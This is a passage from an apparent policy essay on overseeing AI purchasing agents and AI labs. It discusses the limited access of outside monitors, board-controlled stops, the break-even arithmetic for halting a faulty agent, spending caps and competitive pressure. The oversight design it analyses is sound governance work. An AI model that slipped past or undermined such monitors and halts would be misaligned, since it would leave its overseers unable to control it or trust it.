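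Gyges wrote in September, before METR's access began, and METR's willingness to describe the redactions suggests that it is not simply protecting Anthropic. But his comparison with bank supervisors is hard to rebut, because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. A company could give a monitor some of the same protection by letting only the board committee end the monitor's access, so that the executives whose work it criticises could not remove it.

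OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz makes the same criticism but thinks OpenAI chose credible assessors and deserves some credit for starting before anyone forced it to.

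All of these assessments take weeks or months. They might show that a company's monitors miss a certain kind of misbehaviour, which would be very useful to a board, but they are not meant to catch an agent that will lose $5 million within hours.

### What critics say about intervening more often

A board that acts every day becomes a second management team. Directors who choose the agent's suppliers during the quarter cannot judge those choices fairly at the end of it, and nobody else at the company has the job of judging them. A director who took a paid executive role would also stop counting as independent under the New York Stock Exchange's rules.

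This is a good argument against directors approving purchases, but it is weaker against a stop that they set once a year. Having a director on call is harder to defend, because if she halts the agent twice a week, managers will phone her beforehand to ask what she would tolerate, and she will in effect be setting purchasing policy. The board could count her interventions and treat more than two or three a year as a sign that the automatic limits, or the executives, need changing.

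Stops can also do damage. Suppose a needless halt costs the company $300,000 in idle machines and late deliveries, while a justified one saves $5 million. Halting is then worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real is higher than

300,000 / (300,000 + 5,000,000) = 6%

If only one $2,000 order were at stake, the chance would have to be above 99%. The company should therefore halt everything only when there are signs of a general fault, and otherwise freeze one supplier or one type of part. It also needs another way to buy urgent parts during a halt, such as a few human buyers who have kept in practice.

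People may rush to act when they expect a limit to stop them soon. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day if a leading index fell by 7%. The markets closed early on two of the first four trading days, and many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the shutdown. Regulators then suspended the rule. A plant manager who sees the agent approaching its daily cap might similarly hurry through orders that could have waited.

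A manufacturer has little reason to skip these controls for fear that rivals without them will move faster. If an auditor, four reviewers and occasional halts cost $2 million a year, that is about 0.1% of the $2 billion the agent spends. Finding a 1% overpayment one quarter sooner would save $5 million.

It is stronger for AI laboratories, where a company that pauses for a few weeks might lose its lead. White's letter shows that competition already limits what outside monitors can publish. If six rivals adopt the same controls by the same dates, each should worry less about falling behind. But a company that misses the dates faces no legal penalty, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.
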